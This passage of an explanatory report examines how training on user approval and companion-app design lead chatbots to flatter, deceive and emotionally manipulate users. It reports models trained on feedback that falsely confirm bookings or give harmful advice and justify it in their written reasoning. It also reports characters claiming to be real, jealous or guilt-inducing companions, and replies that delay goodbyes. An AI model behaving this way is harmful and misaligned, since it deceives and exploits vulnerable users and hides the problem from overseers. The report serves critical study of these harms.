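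Standard tests mostly missed this behaviour. The researchers ran their trained models on two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often barely moved, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. General-purpose tests contain few of the cues that set off the behaviour. Even a test with the same mix of users would have only 2 gameable users in every 100, so a complete change in how the chatbot treated them would shift the average by two points at most.

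The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to improve the models' behavior in the therapy-style conversations. They did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a company that used this remedy might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

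The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and discard the harmful ones before training. This worked better, but not well. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began discouraging people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to recognise such nudges as harmful. In the therapy and political settings it removed most of the bad examples, but the borderline replies it let through still earned high ratings, and training on those was enough to produce plainly harmful replies later.

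A company may not be able to spot the problem by reading a model's reasoning. When the trained therapy model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning does not always reflect what actually produces a reply, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent. But the result suggests that a reviewer who relied on the reasoning would find a well-meaning explanation.

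### How far the simulations apply to real products

These experiments show that the mechanism works. They provide little evidence of how often it operates in real products, because the researchers chose settings where they expected harmful behavior and wrote the instructions that made some users reward it. The researchers call the feedback in the smoking-type setting unrealistic. Real vulnerable people don't come with a paragraph of background that hints at gullibility, although months of chat history in a companion app may contain far better clues.

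Real votes are also scarce. At Meta, users gave about one heart per thousand replies. If 2% of users are gameable and give hearts at that rate, a million replies would yield about 20 hearts from them, hardly enough to teach a chatbot to treat them differently. But a large service produces billions of replies, which would yield tens of thousands of these hearts, so the danger may be greater for the biggest products.

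Companies also rarely train on votes alone. Meta's experiment with hearts also rewarded helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally went together with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. The reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped little, so they relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts, and replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. These changes in manner and some loss of quality occurred in a product with real users, but they were far less serious than encouraging drug use.

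However, Williams and colleagues' argument holds even if the simulation is unrealistic for most people, provided that a few real users approve of replies that hurt them and the training process is strong enough to find them. The GPT-4o case makes the first condition easy to believe. On the second, Williams and colleagues say stronger training methods should more easily find strategies for exploiting such users. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human raters' judgments led a model to mislead those raters about factual and programming answers. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answers.

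### What people think of agreeable answers

Simulated users approve of flattery because they are instructed to, so evidence from real people is needed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how agreeable 11 leading models were. When people asked for everyday advice, the models endorsed their actions or plans 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The 51% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because a model choosing sides at random would have sided with the writer about half the time.

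The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

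People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat and one of the imagined disputes, they also trusted the agreeable chatbot 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people had less at stake. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

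In the preprint, participants called the two kinds of chatbot "objective" or "fair" about equally often. People can mark a chatbot down for flattery only if they notice it, so votes may not correct themselves.

The main weakness of the design is that Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that always approved only with one that always disapproved. They included nothing in between because people in their trials tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Most people would rather hear that they are right than be told by software for eight rounds that they are wrong. Their preference for the approving chatbot does not prove that they would choose it over a fair-minded adviser.

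Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later filled that gap in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any validation from its replies. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, then chose one to continue with. They chose the agreeable version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

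Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. Its 391 participants rated the agreeable chatbot well above the neutral one for understanding and for recognising their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. So people can tell comfort from information when a researcher asks about each separately, but a single thumbs-up rating combines the two.

The evidence of harm was weaker when researchers compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But some of the earlier effect may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves rather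 than from the agreeable one making them self-righteous.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added a comparison with an ordinary chatbot given no special instructions, which matters more to companies. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic and extremely sycophantic. All four did equally well on plain knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the extremely sycophantic one 9%.

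Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than the other three. Its satisfaction score was 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary chatbot. But the two flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary chatbot, and people exchanged about the same number of messages with all four. In a separate study, 198 people used the same personalities to get feedback on emails they had written. The objective version led people to add more words than the mildly flattering one did, and the finished emails were equally good in all four groups.

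This partly supports Cheng and colleagues' conclusion and partly limits it. The ordinary chatbot already agreed with users' stated views at least 72% of the time, so it may already have been getting nearly all the approval it could from agreeing. A company in that position gains little by adding flattery but would lose approval by removing it, and the incentive to keep flattery may be harder to change. Naveed and Fain also caution that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a chatbot that disagreed more tactfully could close much of the gap.

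Outside the laboratory, users disagree about chatbot flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of flattery by ChatGPT. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern, for example that flattery could validate harmful thoughts, and 1.3% described a loss of trust. Other users liked the flattery, and some compared it to a therapist's acceptance of a client.

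### When approval is a good guide to help

Approval works best as a measure when users can find out whether a reply was good before they rate it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it straight away, so flattery can't hide a formula that doesn't work. The customer in the simulated booking had no such check because they could not see that the tool had returned an error. If the app had displayed the real booking status, users would have disapproved of the false confirmation immediately, with no change to the training method.

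Some evidence for this comes from user ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for chats that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Such chats were a small minority, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

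Among conversations where harm seemed to have already happened, approval dropped only when people had noticed the harm. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and conversations like these received ratings well below average. Others had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement, mostly without showing doubt, and they rated their conversations above average.

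There were few such cases, an automated classifier identified them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had the same bias as the raw votes. They used it to choose among up to 32 drafts for each of 360 invented prompts, all designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. The reward model made such replies neither much more nor much less common, so a reward built with more care than a count of votes can evidently avoid worsening the problem without reducing it much.

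Thumbs-down votes are also an imperfect reward signal. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and at Meta, people who gave more of them on their first day were less likely to be active in the second week. But users can also vote down a reply because it refused a dangerous request or told them an unwelcome truth.

How well a thumbs-up measures a companion app's benefit depends on what the user wanted. If Lena opens the app at night because she is lonely, and the chat makes her feel better, her thumbs-up captures most of the benefit. If she asks whether she was unfair to her sister, it captures how the answer felt, not whether it was right. She may want both comfort and an answer in the same message, and the app records a single vote that doesn't distinguish between them.

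## Emotional resonance and the human-like features that produce it

Emotional resonance is a user's sense that the chatbot understands and shares her feelings. Companion apps produce it through the wording of replies and through anthropomorphic design, meaning features that make software seem human, such as a name, a voice, claimed feelings or a life story. The comfort a user gets from a reply depends partly on who seems to be giving it. When Lena asks whether she was unfair to her sister, "You did your best" means more from a character that has a face and remembers her sister's name than from a page of search results.

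### How emotional resonance becomes a target

A company can target emotional resonance directly by having people rate replies for empathy or for how well they make them feel heard. Microsoft described a version of this for XiaoIce, whose labellers gave the highest rating to empathetic replies that would also move the conversation forward.

A company can also pursue resonance because it expects people to return to a chatbot they feel close to. The clearest record of this comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released an anime-style companion named Ani in July 2025. In a Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained the written instructions xAI gave its companion characters. One instruction was to create a "magnetic, unforgettable connection" that would leave users wanting more. Two people told the newspaper that Musk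 had been championing a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. The company did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

Other companies state the aim in their advertising. Replika's slogan is "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi, a rival app, promises a companion "with Memory and a Soul". Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, take these slogans as a sign that the companies intend their products to seem emotionally responsive. That is a fair reading, but slogans are only evidence of how companies want customers to see their products, and we can't tell from them what the engineers measure.

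Much of the rest is inference by outsiders. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan argue in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness* that many of the harms are foreseeable and preventable results of design choices. According to Iyer's summary, they identify four such choices, all guided by the goal of maximising engagement: human-like features, sycophancy, encouraging users to disclose personal matters, and game-like rewards.

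Muldoon and Parke put more weight on the business model. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which a lonely person comes to an app for relief, but the company earns more the longer she stays and the more attached she becomes. The company can therefore profit from prolonging her loneliness. They accept that selling people something they value partly aligns the company's interests with theirs. An app that did nothing for loneliness would presumably lose its customers. The argument fits best where an app relieves loneliness only temporarily, since the user then has a reason to keep coming back. Muldoon and Parke have no internal company data to show how often developers act on this incentive.

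### From a human-like cue to more use

People tend to respond socially to things that behave like people, even when they know those things aren't people. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. One young woman, lonely on a trip, sent her chatbot companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant and, when she asked how it knew, said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was made up but still felt she was no longer alone.

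She was one of 16 people whom Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. All had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot that began when they were between 18 and 25, and some still were. The interviews lasted about an hour. Thirteen participants then shared excerpts from their chat histories in response to prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation.

Self-disclosure follows the social response. According to social penetration theory, people become close by gradually revealing more about themselves and adjusting to how much the other person reveals. A chatbot has nothing to reveal, but it can generate disclosures. One participant often complained that his family did not understand his autism, and his companion answered that its own family had seemed to hate it for being autistic. He said that this let them relate to each other, that it helped his mental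 health, and that it was worth the $40 he paid.

Disclosure can then lead to attachment, partly because the app can later bring up what the user has revealed, and being remembered feels like being cared for. A Replika user described her companion becoming more endearing as it learned more about her in their conversations, until she came to think of it as "more than a tool". An attached user has a reason to come back, and each visit gives the app more to remember.

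The evidence for this chain is uneven. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites research that ties human-like design to trust and attachment, with differences between cultures. Chen and Hiniker's participants describe the whole sequence in their own lives, but the study has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that people who were looking for romance would have become attached to a much plainer chatbot.

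### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues also counted human-like features in real products. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they kept those that focus on simulating relationships and let users customise a character, then chose the five with the most users. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script through each app on a freshly reset Android phone. The researcher signed up, created a character and tried all the free features. They then bought in-app currency and a subscription, used the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. As the script required, they also returned after 4 and 25 hours away to see what notifications the app had sent.

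Two members of the team independently went through the recordings of each app and answered a fixed list of questions about what appeared on screen. For human-like design, they noted whether the app presented the character as

- able to act in the physical world
- having internal states, such as emotions or hunger
- having a personal history in the physical world
- understanding the user's emotions
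- overly human in some other way.

The pair then met to compare notes. They did not have to agree on everything, because they aimed to miss as little as possible. They recorded 171 instances of human-like design, almost a third of all their notes.

| App | Physical action | Internal states | Life history | Understanding the user | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradot | 19 | 14 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 58 |
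| Replika | 8 | 23 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 51 |
| Nomi | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| HiWaifu | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| Linky | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| All five | 46 | 61 | 11 | 15 | 38 | 171 |

The auditors counted the places where they noticed something, not how often a user would come across it or how strongly it would affect her. An app with fewer screens, such as Nomi, which has no levels, games or shop, also gives auditors less to record.

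Claims to understand the user's emotions, the category closest to emotional resonance, account for only 15 of the 171. This may be because the researcher sent few messages, which left little for a chatbot to sympathise with.

The auditors traced 67 instances to the app's interface and 84 to content the model generated, but could not determine the source of the other 20. At least 39% of the instances therefore came from the interface.

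They also recorded 276 "dark patterns", interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. Common examples were a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X and features that looked free until the user tried them.

The audit shows what a new user would have encountered in late 2025. It could not show how the characters behave after months of chat, and it predates the 2026 rebuild of Replika.

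### Claimed feelings

A character with feelings gives the user something to look after. One student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked why it was worried, and the conversation moved from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fears. Another participant said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it. It kept asking whether she really did, even though she repeatedly swore that she meant it.

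xAI's instructions for its companion Ani, which the Washington Post obtained, told it to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to shout expletives when jealous. Conger's 2025 New York Times report, *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, describes one user's experience. Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day, told it that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. It swore at him and expressed jealousy. He tried to reason with it and then deleted his chat history. The instructions the Post obtained may not match word for word those in force that day, but they describe the same behaviour.

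A chatbot can also claim to be a real person. In the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who was having bouts of confusion. He began messaging "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created, on Facebook Messenger. It flirted with him and professed more than sisterly love. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was, and it gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train there, and he died three days later.

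Messenger showed "AI" beneath the character's name. A notice at the top of the chat also said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. His daughter Julie told Horwitz that she could accept a chatbot telling him what he wanted to hear, but she objected to its claim to be real. Without that claim, he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting for him.

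Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. They also permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages and called them erroneous after Reuters asked about them. Current and former employees told Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two people said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. However, the rules are not evidence that anyone trained the chatbots to behave in these ways.

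### Memory, voice and appearance

Memory has the most obvious practical use of these features, because it saves people from explaining their lives again each evening. Users of Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot complained in app-store reviews that their characters forgot things. Memory also has a strong emotional effect. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that when her companion brought up a small detail from days before, it felt as though he had genuinely remembered. Some apps build on this by giving the character a life that supposedly continues while the user is away. Replika shows users a "diary" of what their character supposedly did and thought in the meantime, and some entries seemed to the auditors to prompt users to disclose more.

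Voices, faces and pictures make a character easier to imagine as a living being. One user preferred Nomi to Replika because Nomi's photos looked like a normal person. Another decided to leave the app Kindroid but could not stick to the decision, because the characters waved and moved their mouths as they talked. Replika places its animated avatar in a room that the user can furnish.

Muldoon and Parke argue that appearance also carries stereotypes. They say companies draw on an old association of women with care and compliance to make the character's devotion more convincing, and the user gets attention without having to give any back. The audit's findings on Linky offer some support. The app accounted for 24 of the 32 instances of erotic or objectifying content across the five apps, mostly images of women. The researcher had registered on Linky as a man who wanted to chat with women, so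 other users might see different content, although such content began to appear before the researcher had chosen a gender to chat with.

### Messages the bot sends first

An unprompted message looks like a sign that somebody was thinking of the user. Linky sent the auditors dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and did not make clear which came from people and which from characters. Turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. While one Character.AI user was visiting her real boyfriend, her companion sent her notifications asking where she was and why she was not with it instead.

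Meta has tested a more restrained version. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes contractor guidelines, seen by Business Insider, for training characters to follow up on earlier chats. In one example, a film-loving character asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers movie-night ideas. The stated purpose is to provide value for users and improve "re-engagement and user retention". According to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a character can write only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user sent at least five messages. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* adds that Meta promised characters would not write again if the user ignored the first message.

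With those limits, someone who does not reply gets one unwanted message, compared with dozens a day from Linky. But limiting the number of messages does not determine what they mean to the person who receives them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants suspected that the platform was partly trying to nudge her into chatting. She also thought her companion might need company more than she did, because it could feel alive only when they talked.

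### Relationship levels and paid intimacy

Replika, Linky and Paradot have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot users earn relationship points, and the auditors noted sudden rises in level that the app did not explain. Ani and xAI's male companion, Valentine, work similarly. According to online guides that Conger consulted, users score points for having long conversations, sharing their hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier topics. Higher levels let them undress Ani down to lingerie.

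Levels like these show the user something similar to an engagement measure as if it measured closeness. They also reward disclosure directly, so a user who would rather not talk about her hopes and dreams advances more slowly. Replika, Linky and Paradot also reward daily visits, giving in-app currency for the first visit of each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so people who collect it are likely to see the prices.

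Apps can also bring payment into the relationship in subtler ways. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the character responds warmly when the user buys things for it. Paradot notifies the user that the character is forming memories of her, then shows an upgrade offer when she taps to see them. It also describes the paid version of the character as "smarter, more emotionally aware", which comes close to selling emotional resonance as a premium feature. Muldoon and Parke report that users received voice messages they hadn't requested and had to pay to hear, with a note that it felt "a bit intimate" to be sending one for the first time.

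They call this pattern emotional upselling, in which a company deepens an attachment and then charges for the next step. They cite an estimate from the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earned about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions. At that rate, a single $9.99 purchase brings in as much as 333 hours of average chat. Emotional upselling might therefore appeal to companies because they gain more from turning an attached user into a paying one than from keeping her talking for another hour.

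One participant's experience shows how hard it is to tell design from accident. Her companion on the app BIMOBIMO would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. The company might have set this up deliberately. But quarrels are also common in the romantic fiction that language models are trained on, and any limit on free messages will run out sooner during a heated exchange.

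### When a feature exploits the relationship

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. Examples that predate chatbots include pop-ups implying that declining an offer lets someone down, and cartoon characters that urge children to tap a button.

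Under this definition, a design must both appeal to the impulse and lead the user to act against her own interests. A character that remembers a birthday appeals to the impulse, but the user may be better off for it. The second condition is much harder to establish from a chat excerpt. A user who spends an hour consoling a jealous character might be losing sleep, or might be spending the evening as she wanted.

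The study's most alarming case involved a Character.AI user whose companion belittled her, told her what to wear and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the companion on a character with a mental illness from a book the first user had not read. The company was responsible for a system that allowed the threat, but the companion's possessiveness may have come from the book.

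With 16 participants, the study can show that something happens but not how often. Even in a random sample, one case in 16 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 30%. The sample was not random, since Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which chats to share, and stigma may have affected who came forward and what they disclosed.

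Six of the 16 had relationships with general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). Muldoon and Parke exclude these products from their argument because the companies that make them have different financial incentives. Yet some of the same behaviour appeared in these assistants, including the ChatGPT companion whose messages expressed worry about losing its user. This suggests that companion apps' business model is not the only cause. A language model trained on novels and romantic role-play can produce a needy lover when a user sets up a love story, even if nobody at the company wanted one.

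### The case for human-like features

Many people use these features because they like them. Rauh and colleagues searched a year of Google Play reviews and read the 20 closest matches for each behaviour in each app. Among the relevant reviews about human-like design, praise outnumbered complaints by 8 to 4 for Replika, 6 to 3 for Linky and 7 to 6 for Nomi. One reviewer was pleased that Nomi felt like "a real person in real time", and another called it "cool and creepy". The counts are very small, and people who dislike such features may never install a companion app.

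Comfort is the strongest argument for human-like features. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Vivian, who talked to xAI's Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, told Conger that she had become happier and more creative, and had gone back to writing poetry. Wongbandue's widow, Linda, said that an AI that guided older people out of depression would be fine, but asked why it had to flirt. Her distinction is sensible. A chatbot can be warm, remember what someone has told it and be available at night without claiming to be a real woman waiting in a New York apartment.

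Practice also depends on some human likeness. When Lena rehearsed her dinner invitation, a chatbot that played the colleague was more useful to her than a list of tips. Rauh and colleagues object that levels and points contradict the claim that these apps help people practise realistic social interaction. The objection is persuasive for an app that rewards long conversations and confessions, because a real colleague may find both tiresome. It is weaker against voices, faces and moods, which could make a rehearsal more lifelike. A character that sometimes disagrees or is busy would probably make better practice than one that is always delighted.

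People also use these apps for play, and a jealous or dangerous character can be as legitimate in interactive fiction as in a novel. Some participants in Chen and Hiniker's study chose their apps for the sexual content. Alex Cardinell, Nomi's founder, told Conger that many of the app's users are divorced or widowed and that a companion can be a safer way to explore desire, since a user can withdraw consent by closing the app. Closing the app is harder for someone who believes the character will suffer than for someone who is playing a game. Two participants in Chen and Hiniker's study repeatedly asked their companions to stop sexual talk, but the companions carried on or soon started again.

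The same feature can therefore suit one person and harm another. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes sorted the 404 regular users in the MIT survey into types instead of looking for a single effect. Chen and Hiniker suggest that characters should match the level of intimacy a user shows instead of always raising it. Users who want romance could still have it, and a man who proposes to "wait and see", as Wongbandue did, would not get an invitation in reply.

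### Present in the app or tuned to a metric

A feature's presence in an app does not show that the company adjusted it to raise engagement. A designer may have copied it from a competitor or simply liked it, a user may have written it into a character, or the language model may have learned it from fiction. Rauh and colleagues define dark patterns without regard to intent, but they infer from the designs that the purpose was engagement and revenue. That inference is strong for points that reward daily visits and weaker for a character that talks about going for coffee.

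| Feature | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that ties it to a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's follow-up messages | Meta confirmed the test | Contractor guidelines name retention as an aim |
| Ani's jealousy | Written instructions and a user's account | Two people say Musk promoted "user active seconds" |
| Big sis Billie's claims to be real | Chat transcript and later tests by Reuters | Employees link the permissive rules to engagement |
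| Paradot's relationship points | Seen by the auditors | The auditors' inference |
| Replika's avatar on payment screens | Seen by the auditors | The auditors' inference |
| The suicide threat on Character.AI | A user's account | A user wrote the character |

Even the best-documented cases in the table lack a published experiment. Meta's guidelines list retention as an aim but do not show that the messages improved it, and neither newspaper reports that xAI compared a jealous version of Ani with an easygoing one. Microsoft did publish a test of XiaoIce's empathy module, in which the number of turns per session hardly changed.

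Replika could run an A/B test to find out whether the avatar increases subscriptions, and may already have done so. An auditor with one phone sees only one version of the screen and cannot tell whether Replika chose it because of such a test.

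## Messages that delay goodbyes

Companion characters often object when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent scripted goodbyes to six apps, then tested the effects of such objections in three controlled experiments with about 3,500 American adults.

### Why a goodbye gives software an opening

People leave most apps by closing them, but some say goodbye to a chatbot first. The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, from "goodbye" to "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot for casual talk, and in 11.5% of 20,810 on Flourish, a wellbeing companion. They also appeared in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from De Freitas's separate work on loneliness. The rate across all three sets is about 13%. The paper's closing discussion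 gives a figure of nearly a quarter of users, which matches only the Cleverbot data.

Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. But they searched each whole conversation to catch people who had tried to leave and been drawn back, so some of the increase may be due to longer conversations having more messages that could produce a match.

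Suppose Lena tells a chatbot at 1:50 a.m. that she is going to bed. The chatbot can reply once more before she puts the phone down, and any answer from her lengthens the session. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls a goodbye a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave, which a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use.

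### Two hundred goodbyes on each app

For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a casual chat. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, using a new account or conversation each time so that the character had no history with the user. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

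| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
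| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5%, Chai at 13.5% and Flourish at 0%.

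Published figures for the overall rate of manipulative replies differ. The paper's abstract gives 43% of 1,200 farewells, while its results section gives 37.4%. The counts for individual apps support the lower figure. They total 374 manipulative replies, which is 37.4% of the 1,000 farewells on the five apps other than Flourish, or 31% of all 1,200. The 43% may be left over from an earlier draft. De Freitas's more recent descriptions also fit the lower figure. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced his August talk, puts the rate at "over one-third", and Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, puts it at nearly 40% for the five apps.

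The abstract also calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real, because GPT-4o played the user. It had instructions to ask follow-up questions and draw out detailed replies, so it seemed keen to talk and then left after four messages. "You're leaving already?" is a fairly natural response to that, and one a friend might give. A user who signs off after an hour might get a different answer. But even without the premature-exit replies, at least 246 of the 1,000 farewells drew another kind of reply on the list, and a character grabbing the user's arm is harder to excuse.

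There is some evidence from real use. The romantic companions in Chen and Hiniker's study kept asking questions past natural stopping points.

### What Flourish can and cannot show

De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish as a contrast, expecting it not to manipulate users. They found no manipulative messages from it and take this as a sign that such messages are not inevitable. They are right about that, since a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and still let the user leave.

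The reason Flourish differs is much less clear. It is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from long sessions. But its chatbot, Sunnie, is also a wellbeing coach that suggests nature walks, journaling or complimenting a friend. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, some of which may have been written as possessive lovers. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the business model from the effect of the kind of character.

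De Freitas also advises Flourish and holds shares in it, according to the disclosures in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-authored on a trial of the app. The farewell paper does not mention this. This is no reason to think the zero is wrong, and other researchers could easily repeat the test, but the paper should have disclosed his stake.

In the trial, researchers asked students to open Flourish at least twice a week. The students opened it on 3.5 days a week on average, more than the minimum, and used it for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week in total. Judged by time spent, Flourish would still look like a failure next to Character.AI, which reported 80 minutes a day.

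### What happened when people tried to leave

The audit could not show whether the messages work, because no real person was trying to leave. In May 2025 the researchers therefore had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 chatbot they had built to resemble a companion app. Each participant then chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie's reply, chosen at random, was either a plain goodbye or a message using one of the first five tactics in the table above. (The experiment left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye, so the Harvard Gazette wrongly reports that all six worked.) A prominent button to end the conversation then appeared, and participants could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

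| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out ("one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics scored higher than the plain goodbye on all three measures, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The "one more thing" hook had by far the largest effect.

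It is also the source of the widely repeated claim that these messages raise engagement "up to 14 times". That figure comes from dividing the 3.37 messages the hook added by the comparison group's average of 0.23. The average is so low because someone who has just received a polite goodbye has no reason to write again. If the comparison group had averaged one message, the same gain would have been about three times. After a 15-minute chat, the hook got people to send three or four short messages and stay 82 seconds longer.

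Across a whole app the effect would be smaller, since most conversations contain no farewell. If users say goodbye in 12% of conversations and the hook follows every time, the average conversation grows by about 0.4 messages, or 2% for an app that averages 20 messages per conversation. Companies care about changes of that size. Meta considered version 12 a failure partly because engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

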